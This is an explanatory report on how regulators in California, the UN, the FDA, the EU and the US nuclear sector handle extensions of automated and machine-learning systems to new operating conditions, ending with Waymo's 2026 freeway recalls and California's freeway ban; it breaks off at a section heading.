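A company with a deployment permit must apply to amend it before making any of seven changes. All seven require an updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation, and the 25,000 or 250,000 miles. The company must also define the new ODD, certify that the vehicles can't drive themselves outside it, explain how the vehicles would react to conditions beyond it, and notify local authorities.

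One of the changes concerns the SAE level, a car's rating on an industry scale of automation. A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over on request, and a Level 4 car does not. The last column below suggests where the updated safety case should concentrate and is not part of the rules.

| Change | Example | Where the new evidence should concentrate |
|---|---|---|
| A different SAE level | Level 3 to Level 4 | Failures that a person used to handle |
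| A new type of road | City streets to freeways | Merging, and stopping safely in fast traffic |
| A top speed more than 15 mph higher | 45 to 65 mph | Detection range and braking distance |
| A new geographic area | A second city | Local signs, road layouts and weather |
| Removal of a listed restriction | Allowing wet roads | Sensor errors in rain, and grip |
| A new make or model of vehicle | A car to a van | Sensor positions, blind spots and braking |
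| Different days or hours | Adding night service | Darkness and different traffic |

A single requirement for all seven is easy to administer, but it does not depend on the size of the change. Extending service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. formally requires as many miles as adding freeways, which Waymo did in 2025. A speed increase of exactly 15 mph requires no amendment on its own, even though going from 50 to 65 mph lengthens the braking distance by 69%.

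The rules also set no minimum for miles in the new conditions. Suppose a company wants to remove its restriction on wet roads, and 5% of its 25,000 test miles are wet. If the car drives those 1,250 miles without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the car fails less than once every 417 wet miles. If all 25,000 miles were wet and free of failures, the company could claim less than one failure every 8,300 miles. A trucking company seeking its first permit must test in all the conditions its trucks will operate in, but the DMV doesn't specify how many miles it must drive in each.

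The list includes neither a larger fleet nor a retrained model, although either can make earlier evidence inadequate. The DMV had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core elements. It dropped the proposal after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that submitting every change would be a burden. The DMV can still demand a description of the safety case through a formal request for information.

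California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) included an eighth change that would need approval under a driverless test permit, a change to how police and other first responders interact with the vehicles. The DMV later removed it because waiting for approval might delay improvements. That is a fair objection to any list of changes that need approval, because requiring an application delays helpful changes as well as dangerous ones.

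### Miles driven in other states

Companies that make heavy vehicles can count some miles driven outside California. They can drive up to 400,000 of each required 500,000 miles elsewhere, or up to 200,000 of the 250,000 required for an amendment. The roads and conditions must match or be comparable to the intended ODD. The company must report its mileage, system failures, collisions and hard braking from the year before the application. The rules give robotaxi companies no similar credit.

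The DMV considers two ODDs the same if the type of road, lanes, range of speeds, environment and traffic are identical. It considers them comparable if they are "sufficiently similar in key aspects" to show that the vehicle can operate safely in California. Those aspects include the type of road, limits on speed and lane use, climate, signs and road markings. The DMV will judge the evidence case by case and has published no numerical test.

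This definition is partly circular. The company is trying to establish whether a truck that drives safely in Texas will also drive safely in California, and the DMV makes the answer part of the test for comparability. Two highways can also share every feature on the list but differ in how often difficult situations occur.

Suppose a truck company drives 400,000 miles in Texas, 1% of them on steep mountain roads, and 100,000 miles in California, 10% of them on such roads. It then has 14,000 miles on steep roads, whereas driving all 500,000 miles in California would have given it 50,000. If there were no failures, the mixed record would put an upper limit of one per 4,700 miles on the failure rate on steep roads, compared with one per 16,700 for the all-California record. But if the company describes the difference between the states only by the total variation distance between their mixes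 of steep and other roads, the difference will look small, at 0.09.

A more convincing application would list the share of miles in each condition for both Texas and California, using road and weather records that the company didn't select. It would then reweight the Texas results to match California's conditions. If the Texas routes have nothing like the thick winter fog of California's Central Valley, the miles driven there should not count as evidence of safety in fog.

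California also counts each accepted mile driven elsewhere as a full mile. In the earlier change-of-season example, however, an old scenario was worth only a fraction of a new one. Counting those miles in full requires much stronger grounds than a general resemblance between highways.

### Do the miles measure safety?

Mileage thresholds have practical advantages. A company knows in advance how many miles it must drive, and the DMV can check the total against vehicle logs without first agreeing on a statistical model. A well-written safety case can hide a lack of road testing, but it can't replace the required miles. The threshold also guarantees some driving on real roads, which matters because a simulator can miss failures, as it did with the model car in an unfamiliar room.

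The threshold screens out very poor systems fairly well. A vehicle that fails dangerously once every 5,000 miles on average has less than a 1% chance of completing 25,000 miles without a failure. But the mileage rule sets no limit on the number of failures, so a company can reach 25,000 miles even with five collisions. Someone still has to notice the failures and act on them.

The main objection is that mileage measures how much the cars have driven, not how safely. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish 25,000 miles in 25 days, possibly all in one season. Even a perfect record over that distance is almost no evidence about fatal crashes, for which the RAND calculation gave 275 million miles, 11,000 times as many. The total is hard to fake, but the company chooses the times and routes, so it can fairly easily make the driving less difficult. The instruction to test "throughout"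 the ODD limits that choice, but it doesn't stop a company from doing most of its driving on quiet roads.

The DMV has tried to collect more useful information along with mileage. It used to require reports of every disengagement, including precautionary and routine ones, but concluded that these gave no meaningful insight into safety. The industry had also opposed expanding those reports. During testing with a safety driver, companies now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or to degraded performance that kept the system from driving reliably. They must report it even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed.

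The narrower count is much less noisy, but the company has to decide which takeovers qualify. This is difficult when the takeover involves a learned component, because the component can mistake a reflection for a lane marking when nothing in the car has broken. If the company leaves out such errors, the record will omit the failures that matter most when the service moves into new conditions.

Records of collisions, hard braking and vehicles stuck in traffic lanes provide some of the missing evidence. A company must submit a year of these records with its first application for driverless deployment. The DMV doesn't list them among the requirements for an amendment, presumably because deployed companies already report regularly, but it can ask for them.

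California could keep its mileage minimum and fix the main weakness by requiring a minimum number of miles in each new condition. It could also publish the number and type of failures that would lead it to refuse an application. ETOPS similarly set both a minimum number of engine hours and a limit on the shutdown rate.

### From 60 to 130 km/h under UN Regulation 157

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, has extended an automated system's limits without requiring a minimum mileage. In June 2020 it adopted UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that drive within a motorway lane while the person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A 2022 amendment,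 which took effect in January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes.

At a steady deceleration of 5 m/s², a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h. At the higher speed, its sensors must therefore recognise a stationary obstacle nearly five times as far away, where it fills much less of the camera image.

Operating experience can't have contributed much to the decision. Honda had leased about 100 cars with such a system in Japan since March 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany only in May 2022, a month before the forum voted. Neither system could drive faster than 60 km/h, so their records contained no miles at the new speeds.

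The technical case rested on requirements that engineers can calculate for any speed. For example, when a slower car cuts in ahead, Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is longer than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before the brakes act. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. At 30 metres per second, it is 2.85 seconds, or about 86 metres. To help decide which collisions a system should be able to prevent, the regulation also uses a model of a competent, careful human driver who brakes 0.75 seconds after perceiving a danger.

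These calculations specify what a car must do at 130 km/h, but they provide no evidence that a particular neural network can recognise another car 86 metres away in rain. Raising the legal limit widened the range of systems that authorities could approve. It did not allow existing cars to drive themselves at 130 km/h, because each manufacturer has to show that its own system meets the requirements. Germany's approval authority cleared the Mercedes-Benz system for 95 km/h in December 2024, two and a half years after the forum voted to raise the limit.

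### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two versions of rules for automated driving systems in general. Both rely on several kinds of evidence, so that one kind can make up for a weakness in another.

An audit examines the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers how it finds hazards, controls changes and responds to incidents. The manufacturer also presents a safety case for the vehicle. Testing takes place in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads. The manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible, for instance by comparing simulated runs with physical runs of the same scenario. Once the vehicles are in use, it must monitor them and report safety problems.

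When a company wants to add freeways, a safety case directs attention to the new hazards more clearly than a fixed mileage requirement does. The company could test rare collisions in simulation, high-speed emergency stops on a track, and merging with real traffic on public roads. But a safety case also gives more discretion to the authority that assesses it. Two authorities could reach different decisions from the same safety case, whereas they would easily agree on whether a company had driven 25,000 miles.

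The binding version is a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement. In countries that apply it, a government authority approves a vehicle design before sale, a process called type approval. Other countries applying the regulation then accept that approval, but their own traffic laws still determine where the vehicle may drive itself. Governments have six months after formal notification to object to a new regulation, so this one could take effect around January 2027.

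An approval covers the system as the manufacturer described it, including its ODD. Under the usual procedure for UN regulations, a manufacturer that changes an approved design must notify the authority, which decides whether the existing evidence is still enough or more tests are needed. If the authority is satisfied, it extends the approval. A manufacturer adding wet roads would therefore have to revisit the parts of its safety case that depend on the roads being dry. The authority can require more evidence for larger changes, which California's single threshold doesn't allow.

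The other version is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It has no direct legal force; a country that votes for it must begin considering the rules through its own process, but can decide not to adopt them. The agreement also allows for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so an authority may not review a wider ODD in advance. A manufacturer might prepare the same safety case under either version, but only type approval guarantees that someone outside the company assesses it before the service expands.

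### Approval in Britain and under US federal law

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises vehicles to drive themselves and specifies where and in what circumstances they may do so. A company must have its authorisation changed before operating outside those limits. The government measures safety against careful and competent human drivers. It planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

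US federal law has no equivalent approval for an automated driving system. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment and crash protection and don't test how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects, require recalls and collect crash reports. It can also exempt a vehicle that departs from the standards, such as one with no steering wheel.

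The federal role also limits what California can demand. The DMV dropped or softened several proposals about vehicle equipment after commenters objected that NHTSA is responsible for regulating it. States mostly decide where and under what conditions driverless vehicles may operate. A company whose cars meet the federal standards can therefore usually expand from one state to another without giving any federal agency new evidence about the roads or weather there.

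## Which extensions need fresh approval, and which can be approved in advance?

California gives driverless-car companies a fixed list of changes that need an amended permit. If developers retrain a component every few months, applying for each change may not be practical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets the maker of a medical device list future changes in an application and make them without applying again. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. Under US nuclear rules, a plant's operator instead compares each change with the plant's existing safety analysis and needs approval only if the change would have one of eight effects.

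### How an FDA change plan works

FDA reviews a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission when the manufacturer changes it significantly, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. In 2022 Congress created an exception, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without another submission. FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

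A plan begins by describing the changes. In the December 2024 text, FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether the updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The second part is a protocol for making and testing each change. It explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, keep the test data separate, retrain the model, release the update and inform users, and it sets the pass criteria in advance. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Suppose each update may lower sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the device detects, by at most three percentage points. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 88%, 86% and then 84%, every version would pass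 a comparison with the one before it. The second update, at 86%, would fail a comparison with the original because it is four points worse.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. It also explains how the planned tests would keep the device safe.

If a change fails its criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the change. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. As with the airline's staged trials, a reviewer would want to know how many times the manufacturer tested the change.

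### A skin-lesion example, inside and outside the plan

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions to help primary-care clinicians diagnose them. The manufacturer validated it with one camera and wants to extend it to smartphones and tablets. The plan gives minimum specifications for their cameras, a minimum performance level and a test method.

FDA leaves the numbers to the manufacturer. Suppose the original software detects 90% of malignant lesions, and the plan requires 95% confidence that it will detect at least 87% on a new phone. If the software detects 90 of 100 malignant lesions in testing, its true sensitivity could be as low as 84%, so the phone fails. If it detects 360 of 400, the lower limit is just over 87%, and the phone passes. The manufacturer can calculate how many lesions to test before taking any photographs. In FDA's example,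 two phones meet the camera specifications and the software performs equivalently on them. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and records the change, but does not need a new submission.

The manufacturer then considers a thermographic camera, which records heat instead of visible light. The plan did not include that technology, so the change needs a new submission. A version for patients, which would analyse a lesion and advise them to see a dermatologist, also needs a new submission. The photographs and the model might stay the same, but a clinician would no longer check the result. The airline would be making the same kind of extension if it connected its runway detector directly to the autopilot.

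By law, every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA adds that changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, which describe the patients and conditions the device is for. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists the addition of a new subpopulation among acceptable changes to intended use, but FDA requires that the subpopulation already belong to the population in the original authorisation. A plan can therefore cover retraining a ventilator system for a group of its existing patients, but not extending it to patients outside its intended population.

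A plan can cover a new phone camera but not a new group of patients, even though the camera could alter the images more, so this boundary does not measure how much the data have changed. The rule is still useful because a change of patients or users can bring hazards that an image test does not measure.

A change described in a plan can also fall outside it if the manufacturer carries it out differently. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to test it against a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers), so the change needs a new submission. Significant departures from a plan can make the device illegal to sell.

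### Use and quality of the plans

A few manufacturers already use this route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The update had to meet the developers' sensitivity and specificity targets for the original device. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers compared subgroup results with those of the previous version.

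Most AI-enabled devices have no predetermined change control plan. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024, with 28 plans among the 168 devices authorised that year, or 16.7%.

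The counts for radiology conflict. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves at most 12 for 2024, but the other study counted 15 that year. Differences between FDA's database and the summaries of individual devices, found for 9 of the 34, may partly explain the conflict. The true share is therefore uncertain, though devices with plans are a minority in every count.

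The published summaries are also incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the plans reported all four elements they looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of updates. In the radiology study, the summaries averaged 5 out of 8. None described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. FDA may have seen this information in the full plans, so the scores measure only what the public can check and don't show how safe the updates are.

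### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk system goes on the market. Under Article 43(4), the provider (usually the developer) must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

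Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that keep learning in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be, and treats the PCCP as the most developed model available.

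The exception may not cover extensions to new operating conditions, which matter most here. The Act defines intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use, so a provider that validates a system for daylight and later extends it to night use has arguably changed its purpose. Read literally, Article 3(23) still excludes the change if the provider planned it. But under one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory and not binding, a system needs a new assessment when its purpose changes, and the exception covers only changes to the algorithm and its performance. A provider can therefore rely on the exception with some confidence for planned retraining, but with less for a planned expansion of the operating conditions.

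Little practice exists to settle the question. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The Act leaves the requirements for aircraft to aviation law, so the airline would deal with EASA instead.

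### Safety components that learn, from January 2027

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) requires manufacturers to involve an independent conformity assessment body in certifying any safety component that has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A neural network that uses a camera to stop a factory's robot arm when a person comes near is part of a safety component, because people could be hurt if it failed. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether the requirement covers a network that developers train once and then leave unchanged.

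The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution, and must set the limits of each safety function. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. For software-based safety systems, the regulation requires data on safety decisions, which the operator must be able to keep for a year so that authorities can check compliance.

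Under the regulation's own definition, a substantial modification is an unplanned change that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new protective devices that affect the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. Anyone who makes such a change in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. If the factory moved its robot from a bright hall to a dusty yard and had to add a laser barrier to the safety controls, the move could qualify. If the network missed people more often after the move but the factory added nothing, the move might not meet the definition, even though it increased the danger. The factory would still have a separate duty to keep workers safe.

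### A wider power range under 10 CFR 50.59

The operator of a US nuclear plant can make many changes without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator compares a proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change alters the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria.

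Suppose a plant has a learned controller for feedwater, the water that its steam generators turn into steam. The controller works between 70% and 100% power, and operators control the flow below that. The plant wants to extend the controller down to 15%. At low power, adding cold feedwater can collapse steam bubbles, making the water level fall before it rises. A controller trained at high power, where this effect is weaker, might respond to the fall by adding more water and then overshoot.

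| Criterion: would the change... | Question for the feedwater controller |
|---|---|
| make an analysed accident more than minimally more frequent? | Will it lose or oversupply feedwater more often than operators do? |
| make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely? | Will sudden adjustments wear out valves or pumps important to safety? |
| more than minimally worsen the consequences of an analysed accident? | Could an accident that starts at low power release more radiation? |
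| more than minimally worsen the consequences of an equipment malfunction? | Could a jammed valve now lead to a larger release? |
| make a new type of accident possible? | Could growing swings in water level cause an accident that the report omits? |
| let safety equipment malfunction with a new result? | Could one software fault affect all four steam generators, when the report considers only one? |
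| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier such as the fuel cladding? | Could sudden cooling push the fuel past its limits? |
| depart from the report's method of evaluation? | Does the plant rely on a new simulation method to justify the change? |

The protection system that shuts down the reactor stays the same, so the questions about consequences are easier to answer than those about frequency. Suppose feedwater problems shut down the reactor in 1 of every 50 start-ups under the operators. US nuclear industry guidance, endorsed by the NRC, treats a more than twofold increase in the likelihood of an equipment malfunction as more than minimal. If the plant applied the same threshold to these shutdowns, it would need 74 start-ups without such a shutdown to show with 95% confidence that the controller's rate was below 1 in 25. At two start-ups a year, that would take 37 years.

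The plant could instead rely on simulations, records from similar plants and an engineering argument. For digital equipment, the NRC accepts qualitative assessments of the design, the quality of its development and its operating history. But the controller's history above 70% power is weak evidence of how it will behave at 15%. Using four copies of the controller might not prevent a simultaneous failure, since copies running the same software can all fail in the same way, as happened on Ariane 5.

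If the plant can't rule out more frequent accidents or a simultaneous failure, it should apply for an amendment. If it can answer no to all eight questions and the technical specifications stay the same, it can proceed without one. It keeps the written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years, so the NRC may first review the reasoning after the controller is running.

The criteria date from a 1999 rule. In May 2025, the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, so their wording could change.

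### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

The NRC's strategic plan on AI for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 distinguishes levels of autonomy, from AI that provides information to a human decision-maker to AI that decides without human intervention. The NRC expects that greater autonomy may require closer scrutiny. On that view, extending the feedwater controller down to 15% power would deserve closer scrutiny if the change also removed the operators' oversight.

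In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They start from existing nuclear safety principles and advise developers to consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it failed. They also discuss the role of people, the design of the surrounding system and how to manage the AI throughout its life. Neither document sets a failure rate or an amount of evidence for a learned component, so a plant still has to build its case under the general rules.

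### The same extension under different rules

The table applies the FDA, AI Act and nuclear rules to the four kinds of extension. Several AI Act entries are interpretations that authorities have not yet tested.

| Extension | FDA plan | EU AI Act | 10 CFR 50.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, same conditions | Can be in a plan | No new assessment if planned, or if compliance is unaffected | Depends on the eight criteria |
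| New conditions | Can be in a plan if within the intended use | Unclear, even if planned | Depends on the eight criteria |
| Less supervision | New submission in the skin-lesion example | Probably a new assessment if unplanned, since human oversight is a requirement | Depends on the eight criteria, including any operator actions in the analysis |
| More units in use | No submission | No new assessment | Each plant makes its own evaluation |

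These rules, like California's list, don't require fresh approval just because more units are in use. A regulator could close this gap by approving a maximum number of units or hours and requiring a new review when that maximum is reached.

The nuclear criteria work best for unexpected changes because they are based on a change's effects, but they require a detailed safety analysis to compare those effects with. FDA's approach is easier to check, since a reviewer can see whether the manufacturer listed a change and followed the protocol, though it depends on how good the list is.

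### Can anyone specify the evidence in advance?

To put an extension in a plan, a developer has to state what could go wrong, and it may not know this for unfamiliar conditions. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) warns that approving medical systems that continue to learn may expose patients to risks that develop after deployment. If the people who certified the Boeing 777's fuel system had written such a plan, they would probably have missed the ice that caused the Heathrow accident, as they did in their tests.

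A regulator can approve a plan without knowing how the tests will turn out, though. For example, it could authorise the airline's detector for light rain on condition that the detector first completes 2,995 wet approaches in shadow mode without a dangerous error. The detector would have a 74% chance of passing if its true error rate were one in 10,000, a 5% chance if it were one in 1,000, and about a 0.25% chance if it were one in 500. The regulator would also need to require that the approaches cover a minimum number of separate storms.

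This works for uncertainty about a quantity someone already knows to measure. If the plan measured only the position of the box, it could miss a delay in the detector's output. The plan could address this by adapting the nuclear criteria on new types of accident and new results of malfunctions. It would require the airline to stop and apply again if it finds any type of failure missing from the hazard analysis, even if the numerical results are within the limits. If the detector drew its box around a reflection that nobody had considered, the airline would lose the advance approval. This requirement would sometimes delay a harmless extension, as FDA's rule could for the ventilator software, but the original reviewers had no chance to judge the risk from the new type of failure.

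The test also has to be sound. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models used to judge other systems. If such a model graded the test, a manufacturer could follow its protocol exactly and still approve a worse version.

Specifying the tests is hardest for generative AI, such as a medical chatbot, because users can ask it anything. In an August 2026 discussion paper on these devices, FDA called it impractical to test every conceivable input and said it was exploring assessments modelled on how clinicians qualify, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A device would first undergo broad tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then show that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. These tests don't require a list of every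 question a patient might ask, but it is uncertain how well the results would predict performance on untested questions.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. That exchange is reasonable only if monitoring can detect errors in time. *AEGIS* points out that FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual deterioration, because deterioration is not itself a reportable event.

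Use in light rain could reasonably be approved in advance while the detector only advises a pilot. The airline can measure rainfall and the position of the box, collect data from wet approaches without giving the detector control, and abandon the extension if it fails. Connecting the detector to the autopilot should need a fresh application, as the patient version of the skin-lesion software does, even if the detector passes every test in the plan.

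## When should an extension be withdrawn, and what should restore it?

An approval, whether in advance or case by case, depends on a prediction of how the component will perform, which may turn out to be wrong in service. The operator then has to notice the problem, decide how much of the extension to withdraw, and later show that it has fixed the fault. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, went through this several times on American freeways between April and November 2026.

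### Indicators and thresholds

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds in service. The term comes from UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products. Serious crashes are a poor indicator because a good system has very few of them, and people have been hurt by the time the count is informative. For the same reason, regulators of twin-engine flights count shutdowns of a single engine. A robotaxi company could count how often its cars enter a freeway lane that a road crew has closed.

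Suppose the company claims that this happens at most once in 5,000 encounters with a closure, and its fleet has 1,000 such encounters a week. At that rate, it should expect 0.8 entries in four weeks. The table compares two possible rules, assuming that entries are independent and that the company checks the count every four weeks.

| Restrict freeway driving after | Chance of a needless restriction in a year, if the true rate is 1 in 5,000 | Chance of a restriction within four weeks, if the true rate is 1 in 500 |
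|---|---|---|
| 3 entries in four weeks | 47% | 99% |
| 4 entries in four weeks | 11% | 96% |

The second rule looks better, but the choice depends on how bad an entry is compared with a needless restriction. The company should choose before launch, because once the service is running, managers have customers and revenue to protect and can nearly always find something unusual about the latest incident.

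A car that fails to recognise a closure won't log the encounter, so its own records leave out the failures the company needs to count. The company needs a second source, such as the road agency's list of closures or a human review of randomly chosen video.

A fleet-wide threshold also reacts slowly to an error that many cars share. If one car handles a row of cones wrongly, the next car with the same software probably will too. The company could therefore close that stretch of road to its fleet after a single entry, until someone has reviewed the recording. It could still use the four-week count to decide about freeways in general.

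### How much to withdraw

If a fault affects only some conditions, the operator can stop operating in those conditions and keep the rest of the service. Waymo reported in a May 2026 recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*) that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. As an interim remedy, it removed the affected conditions from the cars' scope of operation.

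That works only if the operator can keep the cars out of the conditions it has removed. Staff can use weather forecasts to avoid likely floods, though imperfectly. Work zones are harder to exclude because the fault is that the car sometimes doesn't recognise them, so it can't reliably obey a rule against entering them. Staff can route cars around closures the road agency announces, but not around one a crew set up an hour ago. The smallest condition Waymo can reliably exclude is therefore probably the freeway itself.

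City streets have closures too, but a car at 25 mph has about one-seventh of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph and needs much less room to stop. There is therefore a reasonable case for leaving the street service running.

Suspending all operation makes sense when the regulator can't trust the operator's account of the fault. In October 2023, the California DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. With a narrower restriction, the DMV would have had to rely on Cruise's own reports to tell whether the restriction was working.

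### Waymo's first year of public freeway rides

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo expands through closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads. It began driverless freeway rides for employees around Phoenix in January 2024, and later in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It opened freeway rides to the public in those three areas in November 2025. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September.

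Waymo's June recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which the company's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until staff had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

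On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among the signs and flashing lights. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all four areas that offered them.

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all owned by Waymo, so the remedy was a software update rather than a dealer visit. In an amended filing of 2 July, Waymo told NHTSA that the new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Staff had also improved how they identified planned closures and could give a car more remote help.

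Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and, according to its filing, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. But news reports put the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July for Phoenix, the first city. The June freeway driving was presumably without public passengers.

In the autumn the cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes the count from Waymo's next recall filing: eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo had installed an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The last three cars therefore drove into a coned-off closure, on US 101 near Burlingame, three days after a correction.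 (Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates that event to 5 November, which doesn't fit the filing.)

About the same time, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers in this manoeuvre weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back.

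On 11 November the DMV, using powers it had gained in April, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then also stopped its freeway service in other states, which the DMV had no power to require. Two days later it filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on the remedy and that its freeway rides remained suspended.

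### The evidence behind each step

| Step | What is public | What Waymo and the DMV have not published |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | The stages of testing | How many closures the cars met in testing, and how many they entered |
| End of the April restriction | A general description of the new measures | The date, the tests and the results |
| Restart, June and July 2026 | A list of software and operational changes | The pass mark, the tests and the results |
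| Update of 6 November | Its purpose | The tests and the results |
| DMV order of 11 November | The incidents, the finding and the condition for lifting the order | A failure rate that would satisfy the DMV |

Waymo may well have strong internal evidence for some of these steps. It also reacted quickly, since its committee met the day after the events of 19 April and again the day after those of 18 May. But outsiders can't tell whether it applied thresholds set before launch or judged each case as it arose.

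The most important missing number is how many closures the cars encountered. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars encountered twice as many closures in the autumn, the rate per encounter fell by more than half and the June software probably helped, but if they encountered the same number, the software did little. The autumn rate would be 1 in 500 if the cars encountered 5,500 closures, and 1 in 10,000 if they encountered 110,000.

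Waymo's filings also give little information about causes. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank in both versions of the June filing. It describes the defect as the car failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" putting too much weight on avoiding another hazard. To fix the first fault, the car has to learn what a closure looks like, but a car with the second may have seen the cones and driven between them anyway. Tests that show the first fault is gone are therefore little evidence that the second is gone too.

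Another limit of the June software is that its improved response to emergency vehicles, as Waymo described it, applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. According to Freedom Bunker, officers on Interstate 280 were holding traffic so that a crew could clear debris. If the car didn't take that for a construction zone, the improvement Waymo described would not have applied.

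### Fewer crashes and an imminent hazard

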